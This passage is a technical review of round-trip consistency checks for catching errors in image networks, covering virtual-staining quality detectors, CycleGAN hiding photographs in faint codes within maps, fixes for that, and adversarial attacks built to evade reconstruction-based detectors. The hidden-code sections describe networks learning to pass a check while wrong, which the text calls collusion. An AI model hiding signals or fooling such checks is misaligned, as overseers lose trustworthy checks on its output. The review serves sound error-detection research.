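Some of the convincing images contained dangerous errors. One patient's lung transplant showed signs of rejection, with many immune cells in the tissue. A poor version of the staining network produced an image that looked well stained but lacked many of these cells' nuclei, so a pathologist could have missed the rejection. AQuA flagged the network, but a visual check of stain quality might well have passed it.

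### What the labels measure

Oh and colleagues object that AQuA's labels depend on how far the network's training had progressed. Poorly trained networks hallucinate more often, but well-trained ones also hallucinate. A hallucination from a well-trained network is labeled acceptable, so flagging it would lower AQuA's measured accuracy. They also list several causes of hallucination that the labels don't cover, such as measurements with too little information, a shift in the data, and deliberate attacks.

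A result that Huang and colleagues present as a strength supports this objection. They compared each virtually stained image with the real stain using pixel-based measures, including mean squared error, and the scores of the good and poor groups overlapped strongly. AQuA separated the groups much better without access to the real stain. They conclude that pixel-based measures miss changes in meaning, which is plausible, since a few missing nuclei hardly affect an average over all pixels. But the overlap also means that many images labelled acceptable have a larger pixel error than images labelled unacceptable. The classifier may have learned to recognize the texture of images from an unfinished network. This is useful for approving networks, but it is not the same as finding wrong images.

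The test on overfitted networks counts against the narrowest version of this explanation, because those networks failed in a different way. But it doesn't show that AQuA can find the occasional bad image from a good network, which is what Huang and colleagues want a "watchdog" to do in hospitals.

They report that the repeated translations significantly improve accuracy over $T = 1$, where the classifier sees only the measurement and the stained image, with no round trip. This is the most direct evidence that the loop helps. But the loop also gives the classifier images from a better staining network than the poor versions under test. A simpler method could stain the original fluorescence image with that better network and compare the two stains, without a return path. Comparing the loop with this method would show whether the gain comes from the round trip or from the better network's images.

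In a hospital, the network under test would probably be the best one available, so the second opinion would come from the same network or a very similar one. A lung image consisting entirely of red blood cells and scattered immune cells shows what can go wrong in that case. The pathologists unanimously rejected it, but AQuA accepted it because, as Huang and colleagues explain, red blood cells were rare in the training data. The check is supposed to detect such failures on unfamiliar input. Because the image came from a good version, the acceptance counts as correct in AQuA's accuracy.

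### Slides with real stains

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used AQuA to find badly prepared slides among tissue that a laboratory had stained with real dye. Pathologists had graded these slides directly, which avoids the problem with the labels. The slides had no fluorescence measurement, so the series began with the stained image.

On 220 lung images, AQuA made no mistakes. TransMIL, a classifier that uses the same image features but no translations, reached 68.2%. The two classifiers also combine their features differently, so the translations may not account for all of the difference.

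A harder test used slides from 49 sites in the public Cancer Genome Atlas. Huang and colleagues adjusted the classifier using ten well-stained slides and left the two translation networks unchanged. The classifier was 87.6% accurate on 989 new images. The collection contained kinds of damage that were absent from AQuA's training data, so AQuA can handle some distribution shift even when neither translation network was trained on such slides. The researchers had excluded slides whose damage didn't overlap with large areas of tissue, which made the task easier.

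These experiments test whether a real photograph looks abnormal, and they involve no prediction that could be wrong. They are good evidence that a learned loop can detect unfamiliar or damaged images, but they don't show that it can find invented or missing cells in a virtual stain.

### A detector that looks inside the staining network

Oh and colleagues define a hallucination by its distance from the real stain, using whichever similarity measure the user chooses. They test whether a detector can rank images by this measure without access to the real stain. To compute their score, hallucination rejection preference (HRP), they reject the images ranked most suspicious step by step and average the similarity of those that remain. HRP is 0% for a random order and 100% for a perfect one.

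Suppose four images have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, with an average of 0.7. A perfect detector rejects images from worst to best, so the average of the remaining images rises from 0.7 to 0.77, 0.85 and 0.9, and the mean of these four values is 0.804. Another detector rejects the 0.8 image first, then the 0.5 and the 0.6. Its averages are 0.7, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.754. A random order gives 0.7 on average at every step, so the second detector's HRP is (0.754 − 0.7)/(0.804 − 0.7), or about 52%. Like AUROC, HRP measures ranking and does not test whether a score gives the size of an error.

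Their own detector, Neural Hallucination Precursor (NHP), needs no return path. It uses the internal features of the staining network as follows:

- It takes a set of images with known correct stains, often from the training data, and discards those the network stained worst.
- For each remaining image, it stores the features from one layer of the network, averaged over the image.
- For a new image, it measures how far the features are from the $k$-th most similar stored example.

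The confidence score is

$$f = -\rho_k\,\|z\|^{\gamma},$$

where $\rho_k$ is this distance after scaling all feature lists to the same length, $\|z\|$ is the original length of the new image's features, and $\gamma$ controls how much that length counts. A search over held-out examples chooses the layer, the share of images to discard, $k$ and $\gamma$ to give the best HRP.

Discarding badly stained examples distinguishes NHP from an ordinary OOD detector, which would treat everything in the training set as safe. An image that resembles a discarded example should therefore get low confidence. Without this step, the average HRP across all experiments fell from 52.4% to 40.1%.

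### Round trips against internal features

Oh and colleagues trained 140 staining networks on seven tasks. In four of the tasks, the network takes an ordinary H&E stain of breast cancer and predicts a stain for one protein: ER, HER2, PR or Ki67. Some of these networks were CycleGANs, which already include a return network, so they could test two round-trip scores on them. One is the input-side error $d_x$, and the other compares the original and rebuilt input using the internal features of a discriminator. The table shows the HRP in percent.

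| Detector | ER | HER2 | PR | Ki67 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-side error $d_x$ | 3.9 | −4.1 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 3 |
| Discriminator features of the round trip | −6.8 | −7.0 | −3.9 | 2.5 | −4 |
| Discriminator score of the stained image | 3.0 | 11.8 | 9.4 | 24.8 | 12 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 58.0 | 43.3 | 62.4 | 57.1 | 55 |
| NHP | 69.3 | 51.0 | 68.9 | 67.0 | 64 |

The round-trip scores did no better than a random order. Oh and colleagues think unstable training and a focus on unfamiliar inputs explain this, and that the methods may need careful tuning for each task. A more basic explanation is that the CycleGANs were trained to make $d_x$ small on every image, so what remained of it depended little on whether the stain was correct.

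The task itself also makes errors hard to detect. Suppose the network wrongly colors a group of cells as rich in HER2. The return network needs only the shape of the tissue to rebuild the H&E image. It can therefore ignore the color, leaving the protein content in the null space of the return path, and still produce an almost perfect copy.

These results rule out using the plain round-trip error of an ordinary CycleGAN to rank images in these tasks. They don't show that AQuA would fail on the same tasks, because Oh and colleagues did not rerun it. AQuA's return network learned from matched image pairs, and its classifier can use patterns that a single distance misses. NHP also had an advantage, since its settings came from a search that maximized HRP.

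The ensemble consists of several staining networks trained from different random starting points, and disagreement between them serves as a warning. Averaged over all 14 combinations of task and network type, HRP was 42.4% with ten networks and only 13.3% with four. Oh and colleagues suggest that the networks can "hallucinate alike" because they share biases, which leaves no disagreement to detect. Two networks in a loop have the same problem if they are trained on the same data.

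NHP still worked reasonably well under distribution shift. Its average HRP was 49.6% on images with added noise, blur and other damage, and 44.9% on images with small changes designed to fool the staining network. But the networks with the fewest hallucinations often had the lowest HRP, so a hospital that chooses the most accurate staining network may get one whose remaining errors are harder to find.

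NHP's main results average three general measures of image similarity, two of which compare brightness or local structure. Such measures can miss the small hallucinations that matter to a pathologist, as the brain MRI experiment by Kim and colleagues showed. Oh and colleagues therefore tried measures closer to medical use. When they scored immune-cell stains by the brightness inside real cell outlines, NHP reached 43.7% and the ensemble of ten 32.9%. When they compared H&E stains using networks trained on pathology images, the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 35.2% to 33.4%.

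They also showed a pathologist 22 pairs of cases, each with one case among the best 10% by NHP and one among the worst. With agreement counted as +1, disagreement as −1 and a tie as 0, the average was 0.41, so agreements outnumbered disagreements by nine, a modest margin for cases from opposite ends of the scale.

AQuA's main tests show that it can distinguish images made by different kinds of network, while NHP's show that it can roughly rank one network's images by similarity to the real stain. NHP's tests are closer to what a user needs for finding bad images from an approved network.

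Oh and colleagues criticize AQuA for being slow. It takes one to two seconds per image area, so a slide with 1,000 areas would take 17 to 33 minutes on one machine. The speeds Huang and colleagues report for the individual networks suggest that the translations take only a few hundredths of a second per area, so a better implementation might remove most of the delay. NHP would still need less computation, because its search takes about a millisecond for 100 small images and it requires no second network.

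### Predicting the round-trip error during training

A pair of networks can also learn where its round trips are unreliable. *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency* (Upadhyay, Chen and Akata, 2021) starts from CycleGAN's cycle loss. Minimizing this loss is equivalent to assuming that the differences between original and rebuilt pixels follow a Laplace distribution (a peaked curve with moderately heavy tails) with the same width at every pixel.

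That assumption is poor if a few pixels have very large errors, or if edges are harder to rebuild than plain surfaces. Upadhyay and colleagues let the networks predict two numbers for each pixel: a scale $\alpha$, which sets the width of the distribution, and a shape $\beta$, which sets how heavy its tails are. For a pixel that differs by $u$ after the round trip, the loss is

$$\left(\frac{|u|}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta} - \log\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + \log\Gamma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\right),$$

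where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, this is just $|u|$, as in CycleGAN.

For a difference of 5, that setting gives a loss of 5. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 reduces the loss to 1 + log 5, or 2.6, because the predicted distribution is wider and gives a large difference more probability. If the difference is zero, the loss is 1.6 with the larger $\alpha$ and zero with the smaller one. The network therefore minimizes its loss by predicting a wide distribution only where large differences are likely. Lowering $\beta$ also reduces the penalty for large differences, so a few outliers have less influence on training.

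The predicted uncertainty of a pixel is the variance of its distribution,

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,\Gamma(3/\beta)}{\Gamma(1/\beta)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is 0.5 for $\beta = 2$ (the shape of a normal distribution), 2 for $\beta = 1$, and 120 for $\beta = 0.5$, so the result depends strongly on the predicted shape.

This variance estimates the size of the round-trip error, which may be quite different from the true error. The training images have no matched partners, so training never measures how far a translation is from the correct one. If the networks' mistakes cancel out on the way back, the round-trip error is zero, and training teaches them to predict low uncertainty there. The uncertainty is also aleatoric, meaning it describes noise or ambiguity in the data, so a network can still predict a narrow distribution for an input unlike anything in its training set.

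Upadhyay and colleagues tested the method on street scenes, maps, building facades and MRI scans, and report that its translations were more robust than those of other methods when the test images contained disturbances absent from training. This supports using the new loss to train a better translator. It doesn't show whether the uncertainty estimates can warn users of errors, because a network that handles a disturbance well makes fewer errors to flag.

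### Checking a mask against a known answer

In one-shot segmentation, a network receives one example image with a marked object, such as a scratch on a metal part, and has to mark the same kind of object in a new image. For a round trip, the network then uses the new image and its predicted mask as the example and marks the object in the original example image. The correct mask for that image is known, so the check can compare the second prediction with it instead of comparing a rebuilt input with the original.

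Suppose the scratch in the example covers 100 pixels. After the round trip, the network marks 90 pixels, and 80 of them are correct. The two masks together cover 110 pixels, so their overlap is 80/110, or 73%. A low overlap suggests that the predicted mask was a poor example of a scratch, although the network may also have made errors on the return pass.

A high overlap is weaker evidence. If the predicted mask covers only half of a scratch, that half may still be enough for the network to recognize the whole scratch in the example image. If the network mistakes a long, thin shadow in the new image for a scratch, it could also still mark the real scratch on the return trip, because nothing else in the example looks more like the shadow. If the new part has no scratch and the network correctly marks nothing, the return trip has no example to use, so the user needs a separate rule for empty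 masks.

### Forward and backward models of motion

The same idea applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act using only a fixed record of past actions. A forward dynamics model can extend this record by predicting the next state from a state and an action, but its mistakes then become training data. A backward model, which predicts the previous state, can filter out predictions on which the two models disagree.

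For example, suppose a cart is at position 2.0 and the forward model predicts that a push will move it to 2.5. If the backward model traces this back to 2.1, the round-trip error is 0.1 and the filter may keep the prediction. If the backward model returns 1.2 instead, the error is 0.8 and the filter discards the prediction.

The filter works poorly where motion is irreversible. If there is a wall at position 3.0, a push from 2.8 and a push from 2.9 both end at 3.0. The end position doesn't determine the start, so the backward model may return 2.6 for both. The filter then discards correct predictions about the wall, and the program learns less about collisions, which may be what it most needs to learn.

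Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy far from the recorded data. If every record comes from a dry floor, the two models can agree closely about how the cart moves on a wet floor and both be wrong. A rule that keeps a fixed share of the predictions, as the MedianFlow tracker does with its points, would keep some even if all were wrong. Discarding a good prediction usually does less harm here than in a hospital, though, because the forward model can generate more.

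## Can a network learn to pass the check while being wrong?

Two networks in a loop can share a mistake because they learned from the same data. If they were also trained together to make the round trip succeed, as in CycleGAN, the first network can hide information about the input in its output, and the second can use it to rebuild the input. The rebuilt input then matches the original even if the output is wrong.

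### Photographs hidden in maps

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found that networks can learn to pass the check while being wrong. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, they trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turns photographs into maps, and the other turns maps back into photographs. After 500 passes through the training data, both produced realistic images, and photographs they had never seen came back from the round trip almost unchanged.

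The accurate reconstructions were suspicious because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. One photograph contained a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed only solid gray there, but the rebuilt photograph had the dots in the right places. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every photograph, and with CycleGANs they trained on other kinds of images.

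Amplifying the contrast within each small area of the generated map revealed a fine pattern in regions that had looked empty. A real map didn't show this pattern after the same treatment.

They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. The change was already near its maximum at a noise standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But when they smoothed the noise so that neighboring pixels changed together, its effect quickly faded. The return network was therefore rebuilding most of the photograph from faint pixel-to-pixel variation, and much less of it from the visible map.

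In another test, they pasted a tree at two different positions on a grass field in a photograph and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the rebuilt photograph contained both trees. The change for a single tree spread far beyond the tree's position. Adding it to the map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree, so the code seems to depend on the rest of the image.

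Finally, Chu and colleagues chose a photograph and an unrelated map, then searched for a change to the map that would make the return network output the photograph. The search succeeded with virtually any starting map, and the altered map looked identical to the original. The necessary change became smaller as training went on. They conclude that the return network was learning to cooperate by responding to ever fainter signals. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which trained systems met their objectives in unintended ways, presents the experiment as an example of collusion between networks.

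### Why training produces the hidden signal

The cycle loss is low when the photograph can be recovered from the map, regardless of where in the map the information is stored. An ordinary map omits details such as dots on a roof, so its cycle loss is large. Adding those details as a faint code removes that loss without lowering the discriminator's score for how realistic the map is.

Suppose the correct map has a brightness of 200 everywhere on the roof. The first network outputs 201 where the photograph has a black dot and 200 elsewhere, and the return network turns odd values into black and even values into white, so the reconstruction of the roof is perfect. If the first network misclassifies the building as a park and outputs 121 and 120, the reconstruction is still perfect, although the map is wrong by about 80 levels at every pixel of the roof.

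The code also weakens the lower bound on the true error, $e \ge (d_x - \eta)/K$. The return network in this example turns a difference of 1 level in the map into a difference of 255 levels in the photograph, so its stretch factor $K$ is at least 255. Even if $\eta$ were zero, the largest possible mismatch at one pixel would prove a map error of only 1 level. But $\eta$ is also large, because the correct map contains no code and the return network would rebuild a plain white roof from it. A large $d_x$ therefore proves almost nothing about the map error, and a small $d_x$ shows only that the round trip preserved information about the input.

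A difference in detail between the two kinds of image makes a hidden code more likely but isn't necessary for it. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) also found signs of a hidden signal when a CycleGAN translated between videos of two computer-generated actors performing the same movements, where each image has exactly one counterpart.

### Wrong outputs that come back perfectly

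Bashkirova and colleagues show a street scene in which CycleGAN labeled a car partly as building and partly as tree. The return network still rebuilt the car from this label map. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from microscopy. The first network generates a microscope image from a mask, a drawing that marks where cell nuclei should be. In one case the image showed a single nucleus, but the return network recovered almost the whole mask, including all the nuclei missing from the image.

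In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied StarGAN, a network that can add eyeglasses to a face or remove them. When it added glasses, wrinkles and moles disappeared, but almost all of them returned when it removed the glasses. The researchers then told an editing network to change nothing, so the correct output was the input itself. The output differed clearly from the input, especially in the hair and wrinkles, yet a second pass restored the original almost perfectly. The true error was substantial even though $d_x$ was close to zero.

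The hidden signal also interfered with later edits. When Gao and colleagues gave the network an edited face and specified a different change, it tended to return the original photograph instead.

### Disrupting the signal during training

Faint noise destroys the code, so one remedy is to add noise to the translated image before the return pass throughout training. A code that doesn't survive the noise no longer lowers the loss. Bashkirova and colleagues tested this along with a "guess loss", which adds another discriminator that receives the original and rebuilt images in random order and learns to pick out the rebuilt one. The translation networks train to make that difficult.

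To measure how much a rebuilt image depends on hidden information, they replaced every color in the generated map with the nearest color that real maps use, which removes faint variations but keeps the visible map. They then recorded how much the rebuilt image's error rose. The table shows this rise, the rebuilt image's sensitivity to noise, and the overlap between the generated map and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

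| Images | Training | Overlap with correct map | Rise in rebuilding error | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs | CycleGAN | 0.175 | 21.8 | 251 |
| Aerial photographs | With noise | 0.187 | 12.3 | 222 |
| Aerial photographs | With guess loss | 0.184 | 7.5 | 235 |
| Driving scenes | CycleGAN | 0.157 | 27.4 | 447 |
| Driving scenes | With noise | 0.167 | 9.2 | 94 |
| Driving scenes | With guess loss | 0.169 | 11.4 | 213 |

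Both remedies reduced the dependence on hidden information by 44% to 66%. Most of the modified versions also gave the cycle loss less weight, which may explain part of the reduction. The noise version for aerial photographs kept the original weights, so its improvement is the easiest to attribute to the remedy.

The remedies hardly improved the maps. They closed only a small part of the gap to a network trained on matched pairs, which reached an overlap of 0.234 on the aerial photographs and 0.337 on the driving scenes. MUNIT, another translation network in the comparison, had the smallest rise in rebuilding error on the driving scenes, at 2.5, so its round trips relied little on hidden information. Its maps were still poor, with an overlap of only 0.084.

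A network can also pass the check when its errors are visible in the output. With the guess loss, the network labeled the white part of a truck as building and the green part as vegetation, and the return network rebuilt a rough version of the truck from these labels. Removing the faint signal doesn't help here, because the visible colors contain enough information for this rough reconstruction.

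### Filtering out the fine detail

Utz and colleagues remove the code with a low-pass filter, which deletes the finest half of the patterns in the generated image before the return pass. They apply the filter only when computing the cycle loss, so the discriminators still receive the full image.

They wanted to create training data for StarDist, a program that outlines cell nuclei. Each training example paired a generated microscope image with the mask that the return network rebuilt from it. A hidden code spoils such examples, because the rebuilt mask then includes nuclei that the image doesn't show. They compared the filter with added noise and with a separate network that removes noise, then tested StarDist on real images. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of StarDist's F1 score over three runs, in percent. The F1 score combines the share of detections that were correct with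 the share of real nuclei that were found. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps a real nucleus by at least 50%, or by 75% in the strict version.

| Training | Varied nuclei | Varied, strict | Similar nuclei | Similar, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 | 92.1 ± 4 | 77.3 ± 13 |
| Low-pass filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 | 94.1 ± 1 | 85.7 ± 9 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 | 90.3 ± 2 | 82.6 ± 10 |
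| Added noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 | 79.1 ± 28 | 61.1 ± 52 |

The filter's largest clear gain was on the varied nuclei under the strict rule, where the F1 score rose by 24 points. The noise results varied so much between runs that their averages are not very informative, and Utz and colleagues think the noise made training less stable. With the denoising network, some rebuilt masks still contained nuclei that were missing from the image.

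The most useful result for a round-trip check is that the filter made mismatches between the generated images and the original masks detectable, although it did not prevent them. The rebuilt masks now agreed with the images, so a nucleus missing from an image was also missing from the rebuilt mask, and its absence would show up in $d_x$. The filter blocks only the frequencies it deletes, so a code could in principle move into the remaining ones, although Utz and colleagues saw no sign of that.

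### What failed in face editing

Gao and colleagues tried flipping the edited face horizontally, altering its colors, and rotating, shifting or scaling it before the return pass. The network still satisfied the cycle loss while producing faces without fine detail, probably because these changes mostly preserve information. For example, the network can learn to read a code hidden in the face whether or not the face is flipped.

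Gao and colleagues report that random noise partly worked, although the faces still lacked detail. Their measurements don't clearly show this benefit. They asked the network to make no edit, ran it twice, and measured the difference between the two outputs, which should be small if the first output contains no hidden information. The difference was 0.122 with noise and between 0.059 and 0.078 with the other changes.

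Their own solution reduced it to 0.021. It feeds the fine detail of the input directly to the last stages of the network, so the network no longer needs a code to preserve it, and adds a discriminator that judges only fine detail. This suits face editing, where most of the output should look like the input, but would not suit translating photographs into maps, where the fine detail should disappear. *StegoGAN (2024)* instead uses the hidden signal to translate between kinds of images that don't correspond one to one.

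### A return path that the network has never seen

A small mismatch is better evidence that the visible output contains the right information if the return path played no part in the network's training. In that case, training never rewarded the network for hiding a code in its output that this return path can read. A known forward model qualifies if the network wasn't trained to match it.

Even if the first network is frozen, a learned return network can make wrong outputs pass the check. Suppose an engineer freezes a network that turns photographs into maps, then trains a return network to recover the photographs from those maps. The maps may contain accidental traces of the photographs, and the return network will learn to use them because they lower its loss. Training the return network on real maps and their matching photographs is safer, because real maps don't contain these traces.

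Bashkirova and colleagues used a return network of this kind to grade translations. Their CycleGANs also turned label maps into street scenes. To grade these scenes, they trained a separate network, pix2pix, on matched pairs to turn real scenes into labels. They then compared pix2pix's labels for a generated scene with its labels for the corresponding real scene, which allows for pix2pix's own mistakes. The overlap was 0.203 for the ordinary CycleGAN, 0.230 with noise and 0.208 with the guess loss. These figures compare whole networks, so they don't show how well the method would find individual bad images. A user without the real scene also couldn't correct for pix2pix's mistakes in this way.

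The main drawback is the need for matched pairs. People use CycleGAN because they don't have any, and if they did, they could use them to train a better translator. Matched pairs are more practical to obtain in virtual staining, because laboratories can stain the same tissue they have already imaged. AQuA's return network learned mainly from such pairs, although part of its training rewarded agreement with one staining network.

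A check that the network was not trained to pass can also raise more false alarms. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier with an attached network that rebuilds the image from the features of the predicted class. Their check classifies the rebuilt image and raises an alarm if the class has changed. When they had not trained the system for this consistency, the check flagged 33.46% of ordinary test images, so they considered it unsuitable for that system. An independent return path can also cause false alarms, because the network's outputs may differ in harmless ways from the real images on which the return path was trained.

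### Attackers who know about the check

The failures so far were accidental, but an attacker can also search for a small change that leaves the input looking normal and makes the output wrong. An attacker who knows about the check will also try to keep the round-trip error below the threshold.

The check is easier to fool when the pair of networks uses a hidden code. Chu and colleagues could make almost any map decode to a photograph they chose. Someone who can alter the output before the check runs could therefore substitute a map of another town and still get back a photograph that matches the original.

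Most published tests of informed attackers concern classifiers that rebuild their input. An image altered to pass as another class should not look like a typical member of that class, so the rebuilt image should differ from the altered one. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) found that an attacker who took the rebuilding error into account could evade detection, but typically had to make the image resemble the other class. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) also reports that attacks designed to escape detection fooled the classifier less often.

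Qin and colleagues built a detector that combines three tests. The image rebuilt from the predicted class must be close to the input, it must be closer than the images rebuilt from other classes, and the classifier must give it the same class as the input. They set the detector to flag 5% of ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When attacks were designed without considering the detector, 4.6% fooled the classifier and went undetected. When they were designed to pass the tests, 28.9% did. Two earlier detectors of other kinds had missed at most 0.1% of standard attacks but about 98% of attacks designed to evade them.

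Knowledge of the detector explains only part of the increase from 4.6% to 28.9%, because the two figures come from different methods of attack. The method that the informed attack builds on went undetected about 22% of the time even without that knowledge. The 28.9% is also a share of all attempts, and only 46.8% of attempts fooled the classifier. About 62% of those also passed the detector, so much of the protection came from the classifier being hard to fool.

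Some attacks that passed the check changed what the image showed. Qin and colleagues asked people to label altered photographs of house numbers. Among attacks that were made without access to the network's weights, fooled the classifier, and escaped detection, people saw the attacker's chosen digit in 69.7% of images, compared with 14.3% for attacks on an ordinary network. It is debatable whether the classifier was wrong when people saw the same digit. The altered CIFAR-10 photographs did not reliably look like the target class, so the classifier's errors on them can't be excused in the same way.

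More recently, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reported that imperceptible changes to raw MRI measurements led two reconstruction networks to draw a short line that was not in the original. Standard measures of image quality could not reliably identify the affected images. The paper did not test a round-trip check. An input-side check with the scanner's forward model would limit such an attack, because the attacker cannot train or alter the physics. To pass the check, the false detail would have to lie close to the null space or be small enough, as a short line may well be, for its effect on the measurement to be hidden by the network's ordinary mismatch.

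*Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based MRI Reconstruction (2025)* uses a round trip. It simulates a new measurement from the reconstructed image, using a different pattern of skipped lines from the attacker's measurement, and then reconstructs the image again. The two reconstructions should agree. The method requires no new training.

*Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* uses the same idea to repair an attacked measurement, searching close to it for a version that gives consistent reconstructions. According to a presentation of the work, the defense withstands even attacks adapted to it. If other groups confirm this, it would be a stronger result than the classifier studies achieved. But a low mismatch after the repair is weak evidence that the image is correct, because the repair searches for consistency, just as some optical flow methods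 minimize their own mismatch.

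## Can classifiers and segmentation networks be checked by rebuilding their input?

A classifier reduces an image to one label, such as "dog", and a segmentation network reduces it to a label for each pixel, such as "road" or "car". Neither output contains enough information to rebuild the image. With ten classes, a label carries at most 3.3 bits of information. The generative models trained in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) needed about 3.5 bits to encode each of the 3,072 numbers in a small CIFAR-10 photograph, or nearly 11,000 bits in total.

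The return path therefore has to invent most of the image, as in other one-to-many tasks, so the pixel distance between the original and rebuilt images is a poor measure of whether the network's output is correct. Suppose a segmentation network correctly labels a white car but labels a gray box on a gray road as road. If the return network renders the car in black and the box as road, brightness changes by 200 levels at the car but only 10 at the box. A check on pixel distance would flag the car, even though its label is correct, and miss the dangerous error at the box.

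### Rebuilding a street scene from its labels

*This is not what I imagined* (Haldimann, Blum and colleagues, 2019) replaces pixel distance with a learned comparison. A segmentation network labels a street photograph, and a pix2pix network generates a new photograph from the label map. A third network then compares the two photographs patch by patch. It learned from pairs of real and generated patches, taken either from the same place in the same scene or from different scenes with different labels. The segmentation network and pix2pix can be trained separately, so they don't learn to pass information in a hidden code.

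Haldimann and colleagues tested the method on 100 photographs containing boats or snow, classes missing from Cityscapes, the collection of street scenes used for training. The check had to find both pixels from unfamiliar classes and pixels with wrong labels. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.547, barely above chance. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes, reached 0.726 without generating any image. They report that pix2pix's training did not converge, and that slight differences in brightness always set off the detector, causing many false alarms.

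Lis, Nakka and colleagues had better results with a similar method in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019). They used pix2pixHD, a version of pix2pix for larger images, and gave the comparison network the label map as well as the two photographs. To train the comparison network, they changed the labels of randomly chosen objects in correct label maps and generated photographs from the altered maps. The network learned to mark the altered objects, so its training required no examples of unfamiliar objects.

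They tested it on Lost and Found, which shows small items such as toys and cargo left on the street, and on 60 images they had collected of animals, rocks and other obstacles on or near roads. On both datasets, and with two segmentation networks, it had a higher AUROC than two baselines: the disagreement between several runs or copies of the segmentation network, and an autoencoder trained on road texture. The disagreement was often high in places with no unusual object.

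The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies set different tasks. Lis and colleagues counted only unusual objects, while Haldimann and colleagues also counted ordinary labeling mistakes as errors, and they attribute the success of softmax entropy to those mistakes.

Some examples from Lis and colleagues show that their check responds to the prediction as well as the input. The check flagged some people in a photograph when one segmentation network failed to label them, but not when the other network labeled them correctly. An ordinary OOD detector that looks only at the photograph would have given the same result both times.

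The check wrongly accepted some animals that the segmentation network had labeled as people, probably because a generated person looks enough like an animal at that size. A car that brakes for anything labeled "person" would still brake for these animals. The check also wrongly accepted a load of hay labeled as vegetation, and it flagged a fence and a dark sky that were labeled correctly but looked different from those in the training data.

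The return path may not account for all of this performance, since a version that received the label map but not the generated photograph was still competitive, though less accurate. A detector can therefore find many of these objects by comparing the labels directly with the original photograph.

Large errors are much easier to detect. Lis and colleagues also attacked the segmentation networks so that the whole label map was wrong, which made the generated photograph look nothing like the original. A simple comparison of the edges in the two images detected the attacks with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00, although the attacks were not designed to evade the check.

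### Road-anomaly benchmarks

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) is a common benchmark, with a public leaderboard, for comparing methods that find unusual objects on roads. It provides 100 annotated images for its main task and counts any object of a previously unseen kind as an anomaly.

Two 2024 papers report leading results with methods that don't rebuild the photograph. In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on the internal features of familiar scenes and used it to score how unusual each pixel's features are. They report results equal to or better than the state of the art on common road benchmarks. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method, ContMAV, ranked first on three of the five measures on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* leaderboard, and fourth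 and sixth on the other two.

These rankings measure OOD detection, not error detection. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticizes an existing benchmark for counting children and bicycles as anomalies even though both appear in the Cityscapes training images. If a segmentation network correctly labels a child as a person, a good error detector should not flag the label, but this benchmark would count that as a miss. The paper also introduces a benchmark with more varied weather and driving conditions, because the older ones don't test these together.

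### Rebuilding a digit from its predicted class

A classifier's label doesn't contain enough information for a useful reconstruction, but its last layers contain more. Frosst and colleagues used a capsule network, which has a separate group of outputs, called a capsule, for each class. The capsule for "4" encodes how strongly the image resembles a 4 and what the digit looks like, such as its slant or thickness.

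The check sets the outputs of all capsules except the predicted class's to zero, and a second network rebuilds the image from that capsule. The second network learned to rebuild each digit from the capsule for its correct class. If the classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9, the rebuilt image should look more like a 9, which increases its distance from the input. The check flags an image if this distance is larger than for 95% of ordinary validation images, so it also flags about 5% of ordinary images.

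*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* tested this on damaged images of handwritten digits from MNIST. It compared the capsule network with two versions of an ordinary convolutional network. One rebuilds the image only from features assigned to the predicted class, and the other uses all the features in the same layer. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of images that the network misclassified, and the second is the percentage it misclassified without raising an alarm.

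| Images | Capsule network | Ordinary network, predicted class only | Ordinary network, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.1 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 0.0 |
| Fog | 83.7 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 0.5 | 65.6 / 0.1 |
| Changed contrast | 92.0 / 0.0 | 72.0 / 32.6 | 73.4 / 49.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3 / 4.1 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 8.9 / 6.4 |
| Rotation | 6.5 / 2.2 | 6.1 / 1.6 | 6.5 / 3.4 |

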